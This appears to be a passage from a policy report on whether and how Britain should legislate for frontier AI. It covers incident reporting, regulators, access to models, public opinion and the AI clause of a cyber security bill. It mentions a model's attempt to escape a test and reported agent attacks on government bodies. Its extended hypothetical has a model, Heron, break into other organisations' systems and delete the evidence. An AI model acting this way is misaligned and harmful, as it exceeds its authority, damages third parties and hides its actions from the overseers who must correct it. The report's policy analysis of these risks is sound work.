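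A workable law would require developers to give evidence for narrower claims. A developer might have to show that skilled attackers had spent several weeks trying to get biological weapons advice from the model and failed. This would leave some dangers untested, but it would give ministers more information than they can now demand. In September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers' pre-release evaluations were robust enough. Any minister would struggle to answer without a right to see those evaluations.

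### Incidents and the power to stop a model

Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these duties to draft, because Britain already has similar rules. Organisations must report serious breaches of personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. An AI law would need a similar deadline and a named body to receive the reports.

Defining an incident is the hard part. If the definition requires harm to someone outside the company, it will exclude a model's failed attempt to escape a test. Near misses like this are among the most useful things for a regulator to know about, since they come before anyone gets hurt. If the definition covers every odd output, the regulator will get more reports than it can handle. The human rights committee also wanted one public body where people could raise concerns about AI, but members of the public could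 not report a failure inside a laboratory.

A power to stop a model would work best on one that its developer runs on its own computers. A British regulator could order the company to block customers in Britain, and fine it if it refused, but could not stop it from serving customers elsewhere. Ritchie concedes that a British ban would not keep out a virus that someone abroad had designed with the model's help. A ban would work against a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children, because that harm happens when people use the product in Britain.

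The regulator would also need to be able to restrict a model without switching it off. By the time the regulator discovers a danger, hospitals and banks may depend on the model, and suddenly withdrawing it could also cause harm.

Neither power is much use for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so a law has to apply before publication. The business committee noted that Chinese developers especially are publishing such models, and Britain has little control over those developers. Britain could still put duties on British companies that install the models. For example, a bank might have to test a Chinese model before using it with customers. But this would move responsibility from the developer to the user, which the human rights committee objects to in the present law.

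### Liability and whistleblowers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to use contracts to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. If a small recruitment firm buys an AI tool to sort job applications and the tool marks down candidates from one ethnic group, the candidates can bring a discrimination claim against the firm. The firm cannot examine the model and may have signed terms limiting what it can recover from the developer. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm, which in this example is probably the developer.

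The business committee's idea of a statutory duty to prevent harm could help the candidates and the firm, depending on how Parliament wrote it. Some statutory duties allow an injured person to sue, while others, such as the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, can be enforced only by a regulator.

Liability also affects the Institute's testing. Ritchie points out that if the Institute warns a company about a new danger, the warning could later support a negligence claim. Under a voluntary system, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to have its model tested, an option that compulsory testing would remove.

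Employees are often the first to know about a danger. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who had left over safety concerns. British law already protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including dangers to health and safety. But much of what worries AI researchers is not yet illegal, so they may struggle to show that their warning qualifies for protection. A new legal duty on developers would help them indirectly, because they could report breaches of it.

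British employment law generally does not cover researchers in California. Britain could offer them a confidential channel to its regulator, but it couldn't stop an American employer from dismissing them.

### A new regulator or a statutory Institute

All these duties need someone to enforce them, and the proposals disagree about who it should be.

The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko would protect the Institute from ministers without making it a regulator. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in June that he had drafted a private member's bill to make the Institute an independent statutory body, but the bill did not come up in the ballot that decides which ones get time. The Institute would test models before and after deployment, and advise the government and Parliament. Ministers would make every decision about a dangerous model and would act on the Institute's advice, if necessary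 by using "Henry VIII powers", which let them amend Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation.

The campaign group ControlAI, which also published the letter supporting Sobel's bill, proposes making the Institute the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The main attraction is the Institute's expertise, since few people can test these models well and a separate regulator would have to compete with the Institute for them.

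Ritchie wants the Institute and the regulator to be separate bodies, with strict limits on what the Institute could pass on. Companies might otherwise tell the Institute less, fearing that the regulator would use the information against them. Ritchie says that companies already trust the Institute not to share confidential information with Ofcom or the competition regulator, and that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago.

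If the limits are strict enough to reassure companies, the separation could leave the Institute unable to report a serious danger to the regulator, the only body with the power to act. Parliament could allow an exception for urgent dangers, but that would worry companies. It would be better to require the company itself to report the finding to the regulator, and to keep the Institute's confidentiality for everything else.

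A stronger law would also weaken the argument for keeping the Institute separate from the regulator, because a company that must hand over its model can't refuse out of dislike for the regulator. But the company could still be unhelpful in ways a law couldn't easily prevent, such as not explaining how the model works or not mentioning a problem nobody had asked about. Much of the Institute's value comes from what companies tell it voluntarily, so keeping it separate is probably right, provided the regulator has enough technical staff to understand what companies send it.

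The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a general AI regulator, which neither body would be. This regulator would write codes of practice, monitor AI across the economy, and punish wrongdoing. It would deal with biased recruitment software as well as frontier models, and a new organisation might find it hard to do both well. The Conservative peer Mark Harper opposed a single regulator in the June debate and preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. His plan would avoid the cost of a new body, but no regulator would be responsible for frontier models themselves.

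There is also a case for delaying a frontier regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said that one might eventually be needed, but that safety standards were still immature. It raised the possibility of giving ministers interim powers and leaving the regulator to a later bill, with a clear timetable. Giving ministers powers would be quicker than setting up an organisation. Labour's record since 2024 is a reason to put the timetable in the Act that grants those powers.

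### One dangerous model under each proposal

A hypothetical American company, Northgate, launches a powerful model called Heron in Britain and runs it on its own computers in the United States. Two weeks later, Northgate's test team discovers that, on long tasks, Heron sometimes breaks into other organisations' systems and deletes the evidence. No customer has complained. Northgate's managers think the behaviour is rare and want to fix it in the next version, due in three months.

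Under present law, Northgate does not have to tell the British government what its team found. If Heron had exposed British customers' personal data, the company might have to report the breach, but a test result alone would not require a report. Hacking is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but the offence depends on a person's knowledge and intent, and nobody at Northgate told Heron to break in. The company could voluntarily warn the Institute, which could then urge Northgate to withdraw Heron. Ministers could also warn the public, but Northgate could keep selling the model. The cyber bill before Parliament might change this if British essential services relied on Heron.

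If Parliament had closed all ten gaps the business committee identified, Northgate would have had to give officials access and produce safety evidence before the launch. Officials might have found the problem then. If not, Northgate would have had to report it when it was discovered later, as long as the law counted test results as incidents. Officials could have suspended Heron in Britain while the company worked on a fix. A member of the test team who thought the managers were hiding something would have had legal protection for saying so, at least if they worked in Britain, and any victims would have had a clearer route to compensation.

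Under the human rights committee's plan, Heron would need prior approval if it counted as high risk. Once Northgate knew about the hacking, it would have to act under its due diligence duties, and the new regulator could take Heron off the British market. British businesses that had built products on Heron would have duties too. If officials decided that Heron could evade effective human control and risked very serious harm, the committee's ban might apply, which would stop Northgate from offering it in Britain.

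Holmes's bill would have less immediate effect. Northgate would need an AI officer, who ought to object to the managers' plan, and accredited auditors could examine how the company had handled the finding. The AI Authority could tell ministers that no existing regulator was responsible for Heron. But the bill would not give the Authority a general power to withdraw a model, and ministers would have to make further regulations before anyone faced a penalty.

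Sobel's bill would apply only if Heron were a superintelligence. A model that is good at hacking and at hiding what it has done could be very dangerous and still fall far short of that. If Heron were such a model, the bill would give Northgate no new duty.

The choice of enforcer would matter most in the first few days. Under Tarassenko's proposal for a statutory Institute, Northgate's finding could lead to expert advice, and ministers would decide what to do. If the Institute were the regulator, as ControlAI proposes, it could test Heron and order changes. Under Ritchie's proposal for two bodies, Northgate might tell the Institute in confidence but not the regulator, so the law would need to require Northgate to report to both.

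None of these bodies could act until someone told them about the finding. Heron deletes the evidence of its break-ins, so outsiders might take months to notice, but Northgate's test team already knows. For a danger like this, a duty to report test results, together with protection for the people who ran the tests, would do more good at first than the power to stop the model.

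## The arguments for and against Britain legislating now

The government's main argument against a new AI law is that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, as Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on the BBC on 6 December 2026. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### The fear of losing access

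Reynolds said the challenge would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought a law requiring independent testing of models before release would be counter-productive.

This is partly an argument about safety. According to Business Quarter, Reynolds accepted that more capable models create security problems but said Britain needed the same technology to deal with them. For example, if a new model were very good at finding flaws in hospital software, a hospital's security staff would want to use it first. If the developer kept the model out of Britain to avoid a British test, criminals abroad could still use it against the hospital.

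Ritchie sees some merit in this, but argues that it works best where defence is easier than attack, and that in biology attack is easier. Someone whose engineered virus is too mild can try again, but if a vaccine comes late, many people will already have been harmed. Access to the newest model would then help defenders less, and people in Britain who wanted to misuse it would also have it.

The day before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before their commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and contrasted the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with the AI Security Institute's £80 million. Metreweli and Reynolds may agree that testing should be normal, but they differ on how firm the requirement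 should be, since Reynolds would leave companies free to refuse.

Britain has had trouble getting access to models even without such a law. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records Byrne reminding Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in July that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute before launch. A law could still make delays and refusals more common.

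### What developers did where rules exist

Companies have often launched AI products late in the European Union, which has stricter digital rules than Britain or the United States.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Rules in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Unclear |
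| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | Indefinite | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | Unclear |

The Meta case is the best evidence for Reynolds, because British companies could use models that their European competitors could not. Britain also got Bard and Claude on the day they launched. But the known disputes were about personal data and competition, and Britain had kept the EU's data protection law almost unchanged. Sora reached Britain and the EU on the same day, although Britain had no AI law.

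Companies have also changed their products to stay in a market. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, made changes and restored it about four weeks later.

The EU's AI Act is a closer comparison with what Labour promised. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the EU and elsewhere five days later. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply, but stayed in the European market. The Act is still an incomplete test because the European Commission's power to fine these developers was not due to start until August 2026, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

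Since January 2026, California has required large frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence that Britain could legislate without driving companies away, because companies will accept more regulation from their home state than from a smaller foreign market, and California does not require outside testing before release.

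These cases suggest that a British law on safety plans and incident reports would pose little risk to access. Compulsory testing before release is riskier, especially if it takes months, but nobody has tried it on frontier models for long enough to know how great the risk is.

Delaying access to new models for testing also does more harm than it did in 2023. Open-weight models are now only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If British companies had to wait five months for each new closed model, attackers might be able to download something almost as good by the time the wait ended. Any law that requires testing therefore needs a short deadline for the testers, and probably a way for hospitals, banks and other defenders to use a model while the tests continue.

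### Whether Britain can regulate foreign companies

Reynolds also argued that no single country could pass such a law, because much of the race is between the United States and China. He thought proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026) quoted him in the Press Association report *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

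The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, accepts that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

Byrne answers that Britain can set its terms at the point of sale. A Japanese car has to meet British safety standards before a dealer can sell it in Britain, and Parliament doesn't need power over factories in Japan to require this. An AI company could likewise be made to choose between meeting British terms and giving up British customers. Ministers have already used this kind of pressure. In his October speech at Imperial College London, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and to have had the British position "upheld in practice". He was referring to Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of women without their consent. The government's October amendment to the cyber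 bill would go further, if Smith is right that it reaches AI companies anywhere in the world.

Byrne is right about products, but a condition of sale would do little about a model that a company uses only inside its laboratory in California, or about open weights that a Chinese developer has already published. It would also work only if selling to British customers were worth the cost of complying. Companies would probably accept a duty to report incidents, but they might not accept a long wait before every launch.

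Reynolds's phrase "no one to regulate" is too strong in any case, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Ritchie also argues that acting alone would help Britain diplomatically, by giving it more to bargain with in international talks, along with evidence about which rules work. Burnham's government has chosen to seek international agreement first. This avoids passing a British rule that other countries later contradict, but it means asking them to accept duties that Britain has not imposed at home.

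### Goodwill and the Institute's early access

On the day of Reynolds's interview, the Guardian reported a narrower worry among officials, that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had already described the Institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

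This is a strong argument. OpenAI has let the Institute test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and a company that resented a regulator could comply with the letter of a law and give much less access. No EU government was known to have Mythos Preview when the Institute tested it, but the same was true of the many governments that have no AI law. The Institute's skill is therefore at least as good an explanation for its access as Britain's light regulation.

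The business committee replies that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing. A company can withhold a model, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the Institute's. Ritchie thinks cooperation will weaken when it matters most. The Institute now gives companies a useful service for free, and its report on Mythos drew as much attention to the model's abilities as to its risks. A company will be less keen on testing if it expects the result to delay a valuable product.

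Some people in the industry make a similar argument. Ritchie quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that when an individual company's change to its own rules matters so much, this is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing".

Byrne gave Burnham a recent example on 30 November. According to the transcript Byrne published, he said Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as protecting security measures from attackers. The public has to take the company's word for that, but a regulator with a right to see the full report could check whether the redactions were justified.

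### Rules that date quickly and regulators that already exist

Even a government willing to confront the companies might hesitate to legislate for a technology that changes this fast. Ritchie notes that in 2024 the best systems could barely search the web on their own. A bill drafted that year might not have covered AI agents breaking into other companies' networks. Parliament would have had to amend it almost at once, or companies would have spent money complying with rules about outdated risks.

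The business committee agrees that regulation must become more flexible. One way to do this is to put lasting duties in an Act, such as reporting serious incidents, and leave technical thresholds to secondary legislation, though Parliament would then have less say over the thresholds. Some duties written in 2024 would have dated very little. For example, a requirement to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have covered the Hugging Face break-in two years later.

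Reynolds also defended relying on existing regulators (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). Mark Harper, the Conservative peer who opposes a single AI regulator, said existing ones should balance any AI principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A new regulator would also have to learn each industry, and would give firms such as banks a second set of instructions.

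The Joint Committee on Human Rights examined how the law works for people affected by AI and called it "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates their work, so a person can be harmed by AI and have no way to get redress.

The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds criticised the government's approach in the Commons, saying that the Institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The minister had just listed the rules that apply when people use AI and the new powers over chatbots. Dodds's example shows that somebody needs the power to act on a warning, but not that making the Institute's present tests compulsory would have helped. Those tests concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, so a law would have to specify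 what the testers should look for.

### Investment and trust

Ministers have reportedly worried since at least early 2025 that regulation could deter investment. A company can open a research office in many other places, and uncertainty about future rules may put it off Britain even if the rules turn out to be mild. Start-ups may also find compliance harder than large companies such as Google do, because they have fewer lawyers.

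A law covering only "the handful of companies" that Labour's manifesto proposed to regulate would spare almost all start-ups. The EU's rules have not kept the large companies away, either. In November 2025, three months after the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich, although companies choose locations for many reasons and it might have expanded faster without the Act.

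The business committee makes the opposite economic argument. It says that Britain will gain most by spreading AI through the economy, and that this will not happen unless people trust it. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures are upper estimates and depend on businesses using AI well.

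Blair McDougall, then the minister responsible for small businesses, gave the committee's view some support in July, when he told MPs that AI adoption was "often quite widespread but quite shallow". He gave confusion and lack of trust as two of the reasons. At the same hearing, the Conservative MP John Cooper described a well-known company that had asked Newcastle University to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted. A frontier AI law would not help that company, though it might reassure a hospital or bank that knows what it wants to do with a model but cannot check whether the model is safe.

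Ritchie's economic argument, about dependence, is stronger. Britain regulated its banks lightly before 2008, which looked good for growth until the banks' risks came to light. If public services come to rely on a few foreign models, a fault in one model could affect all of them at once. The more widely the government spreads AI, the more damage such a fault would do.

### Catastrophic risks or present harms

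Supporters of a law disagree about what it should prevent. According to Rough, researchers are still debating what risks AI poses, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

In early 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The peers wanted ministers to deal first with more immediate dangers, such as cyber-attacks and child sexual exploitation, and warned that too much caution could make Britain miss an AI "goldrush". Lord Chris Holmes, whose bill covers the whole economy, also says that AI legislation "is not a future concern". He cites benefit claimants, job seekers, scam victims and transplant patients among the people already affected.

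Supporters of legislating now think there may not be time for a second attempt. Breese reports that pressure for a frontier law grew in the autumn of 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over AI companies' failure to act responsibly. Coxon believes that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ritchie points to similar fears among the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has spoken of a 20% chance of annihilation.

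Nobody can check these numbers, and they may reflect little more than the mood of the people giving them. But Ritchie argues that engineers who gave their own plane a one in five chance of crashing would not be allowed to sell it, even if their estimate was wrong.

The argument for legislating on present harms first is that lawmakers know much more about them. If software rejects a candidate because of her race, she has suffered an identifiable wrong, and a court can tell whether a new right has helped her. But no court could remedy a catastrophe afterwards, which is the argument for legislating on catastrophic risks first.

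But the two lists now overlap. In 2024 the peers counted cyber-attacks among the nearer dangers, and by October 2026 frontier companies' agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Requiring developers to contain their agents would address an existing harm and also reduce the risk of losing control of a more capable system.

A frontier law would address only some of the harms from AI at work or in public services. It would not help a job candidate rejected by an employer using simple software, for example. Parliament could pass one law for frontier developers and another for these other uses. A single bill covering everything would please more campaigners, but a short frontier bill would not have to wait for agreement on which harms matter most.

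### What the public wants

Large majorities in Britain favour regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. Given a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% about two years earlier. The survey also found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

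Later polls had similar results. Ritchie cites one from December 2025 in which 89% wanted a new independent AI regulator, and one from 2026 in which 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. In the 2026 poll, a majority of each party's voters supported stronger laws, as did 79% of those most hopeful about AI, who made up 16% of respondents.

Nearly four in five respondents supported a British AI regulator in YouGov polling, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. In the same polling, 96% wanted audits of powerful systems, 90% wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models, and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety.

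Some of these figures are weaker evidence of public support than they look. Few people would object to shutting down an AI if pollsters described it as "unsafe", and approval before training is easy to support if nobody mentions a drawback. Reynolds's argument is about a drawback, so it would be most useful for pollsters to ask whether people would still want compulsory tests if British hospitals and businesses had to wait several months for the newest models. Many might say yes, given how little they trust the companies.

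People also do not necessarily vote on the issue. Ritchie expects AI to be a defining subject in doorstep conversations with voters by 2029, but admits that it is not yet the main one. Ministers can therefore ignore an 85% majority for some time without losing votes over it.

### Parties, companies, unions and campaigners

The Conservatives have no single position. Harper would keep to the last Conservative government's approach, while Holmes wants a new AI Authority. The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto promised a framework covering every sector, and the Greens' called for a precautionary approach, in line with Britain's European neighbours.

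Reform UK has so far concentrated on Britain's lack of influence over AI. Its MP Danny Kruger said that decisions by Anthropic and the American government about who could use Mythos and Fable had shown that "we in this country are irrelevant to the big decisions about AI". That complaint could lead to a British law or to more spending on British AI. Ritchie thinks a bill could appeal to both Reform and Green voters, because both dislike the power of the billionaires who own AI companies.

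Burnham spoke to AI companies, including Anthropic, before his November appearance. Some people in the industry told him that intervention was needed, but that is much less than asking for a British Act. A company that operates everywhere would usually prefer one international standard to a different test in each country, so it can sincerely support regulation and still oppose the first country that tries it. On the programme that interviewed Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, went much further and called for a pause in AI training. The trade body techUK welcomed the Conservatives' plan in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators.

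Unions have mostly focused on how employers use AI. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, published a draft bill that would make employers consult workers before using high-risk AI and give workers a right to have a person review important decisions. Such a law would affect employers that use AI, such as Amazon in its warehouses, sooner than developers such as OpenAI.

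Campaigners who want a law now also disagree about whom it should bind. The Open Rights Group wants one built around the rights of people affected by AI. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* is a draft law to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict the systems that might lead to it, and require progress towards an international ban. Narayan has dismissed the need for such a law, partly because he believes copyright already makes it illegal to build a frontier language model in Britain. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

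## The powers taken through other laws

Labour has no AI Act, but it has changed several other laws to deal with AI. Most of these laws apply to people who misuse AI or to organisations that use it. A late addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, however, may let ministers set rules for the developers of AI models.

Where the table gives two figures for a fine, the maximum is whichever is higher.

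| Law | What triggers it | Who must comply | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended | Making, requesting or sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent | Individuals | Police and courts; prison or a fine | In force |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal content, or content harmful to children | Social networks, search services and pornography sites | Ofcom; £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In force |
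| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 248 | Regulations that ministers have yet to write | Whoever the regulations name | Depends on the regulations | Power exists; unused by mid-October |
| Data protection law on automated decisions | A significant decision about someone with no meaningful human involvement | Organisations that use personal data | Information Commissioner; £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force |
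| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Poor security or a serious cyber incident | Essential services and some of their suppliers | Regulators for each sector; £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Not yet law |

### Sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them

Sharing a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person it shows has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the offences of creating such an image of an adult and asking someone else to create one. These took effect in February 2026, a few weeks after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images on X, Elon Musk's social network.

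These offences apply to the person who makes the request. Police can prosecute a man who uses an app to undress a photograph of a colleague, but the company that sold him the app commits neither offence just by selling it. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, therefore told MPs in January 2026 that ministers would use the Crime and Policing Bill, now an Act, to criminalise the supply of "nudification" tools, which are designed to create intimate images without consent. Ministers had already put a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, in the bill for tools made to produce child sexual abuse images.

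A ban on tools "designed" for this purpose is easier to apply to an app that advertises itself as undressing women than to a general image generator whose safeguards fail. Many suppliers are also abroad, where British police have little power. In October 2026 Narayan was still telling Parliament that people were using nudification tools to humiliate and blackmail others.

### Chatbots and section 248

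Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 with social networks and search engines in mind. Companies that run them must assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to reduce it and protect children from some legal material. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do this, and can ask a court to order internet providers to block its service.

In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites to answer a question. A service that generates pornography must check users' ages. But a companion app that talks to one teenager at a time, using only what its model learned in training, may fit none of these descriptions.

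The Grok case exposed this gap. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 because people were sharing the images there. It then said that the way the Act treats chatbots prevented it from investigating how the separate Grok app created illegal images. Ofcom's power to act therefore depended on which app the user had opened, even if the model and the picture were the same.

Starmer promised in February to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Ministers probably intended to do this through section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act, since it covers harms from illegal AI-generated content. No company has a new duty until ministers write the regulations, and according to Rough they had written none by mid-October.

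Section 248 also looks like a poor substitute for a frontier AI bill, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's network may cause great damage without generating any illegal content.

### Decisions with no person involved

Data protection law is the one area in which Labour has loosened the rules on AI. Previously, organisations could make a significant decision about someone by computer alone only if the person gave explicit consent, a contract required it or another law allowed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have generally been free to make such decisions since February 2026, provided that they follow certain safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

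For example, an employer may now let software reject job applicants. The employer must tell them about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and have a person review it if they ask. These safeguards do not apply if a manager has already considered each application properly, because the decision was not fully automated. Cases are harder when a manager spends a few seconds approving whatever the software recommends. The law requires "meaningful" human involvement, so a quick approval should not count, but an applicant cannot easily find out how long the manager spent.

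The duties fall on the employer as the user of the software. The developer of the underlying model usually has no part in the decision and so has no duty to explain it.

### The ordinary duties in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most important of these laws for frontier AI, although ministers did not write it with that in mind. It updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to secure their computer systems and place similar duties on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies. In *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, Shelby (2026) calls the bill the most significant reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade.

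Much of the change is in who must comply. According to Westminster Brief, a minister in the Lords listed data centres above a certain size, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized managed service providers. Managed service providers run IT for other organisations, for instance by giving remote support to staff. They have deep access to their customers' systems, so an attacker who gets into one may be able to reach all its customers.

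Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", whose failure would disrupt an essential or digital service. Narayan told MPs in February that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that the critical supplier rules would bring in smaller providers on which essential services depend (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

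The bill would require the organisations it covers to send their regulator a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, would also receive the notices. Data centres, managed service providers and digital services would then have to tell customers who had probably been harmed. Organisations would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted any service. This matters for AI agents because an agent could spend weeks inside a network without interrupting a service.

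Penalties would come in two tiers. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026) gives the lower maximum as £10 million or 2% of global turnover and the higher as £17 million or 4%. Ministers could also direct organisations to act when an incident threatened national security. In late August they proposed a further power to restrict risky technology suppliers, according to Townsend's *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

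The bill would make it harder for an AI agent to break into a hospital or power company. But most of its ordinary duties fall on the organisations that an agent might attack, and better defences might not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026. In a written statement on 7 September, Narayan said that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards. He also said that existing good practice for controlling agents, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. The bill as it then stood did not require the people running the agents to follow that practice.

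### The AI clause of 19 October

Before the AI clause, members of the Lords were already asking how far the bill applied to AI companies. In August the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

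On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven attacks and "loss of control", meaning AI systems that evade human oversight. His examples of possible additions were reporting of near misses, ways of reducing AI risk across organisations, and proper reviews of AI incidents. Ministers tabled their amendment a week later.

The clause's stated aim of learning from AI security incidents is compatible with the broad inspection and testing powers that Smith found in it. An investigator who wants to know why an agent broke into a power company may need the developer's logs and a chance to run the model again. A minister with the power to demand these could use it after a serious incident or, if the wording is as loose as Smith believes, for routine inspections. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far to trust ministers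 with a broad power that they say they want for a narrow purpose. Ministers could settle much of it by limiting the regulations to incidents and near misses.

Smith's complaint about powers over companies anywhere in the world is weaker, because the bill already had that reach. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it applies to anyone who provides the relevant services in the United Kingdom, wherever the company is established, so a cloud company in Seattle with British customers would have to comply. The new step is to extend that reach from companies that sell IT services to companies whose models are used in those services.

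That step could cause problems with open-weight models, because the "critical supplier" might be a Chinese laboratory that has no contract with the British company using its model and does not know the company exists. A British regulator could demand test results from the laboratory, but would have little means of enforcing the demand.

Smith also fears that the clause would slow Britain's access to new models. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI law at the time, so a frontier AI law cannot explain the 7%. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how stricter rules might affect releases, but only a rough one, since the two markets differ in other ways.

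Cyber security companies were more concerned about the practical details. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks said that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how ministers defined an incident. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), she also wanted organisations to monitor their AI agents as they ran. Her company sells security products, so it would benefit from this, but she has a point, because an organisation cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

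Telecompaper reported that the October package would also limit information sharing with other countries to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan and Singapore have AI safety institutes but are outside those groups. If the limit applied to reports about AI, Britain might struggle to warn them about a dangerous agent.

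### What ministers would decide later

Because ministers will write the clause's detailed rules only after consulting industry, new duties for AI companies are unlikely to start before 2027.

The government has also left other parts of the bill until later. It has promised to use secondary legislation to clarify how organisations must manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contract terms, security checks or continuity plans. There will also be a statutory code of practice. In September, Narayan said ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous AI systems through that code, technical guidance or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to judge an organisation's security. A hospital might therefore have to follow rules on AI agents that are not in the Act itself.

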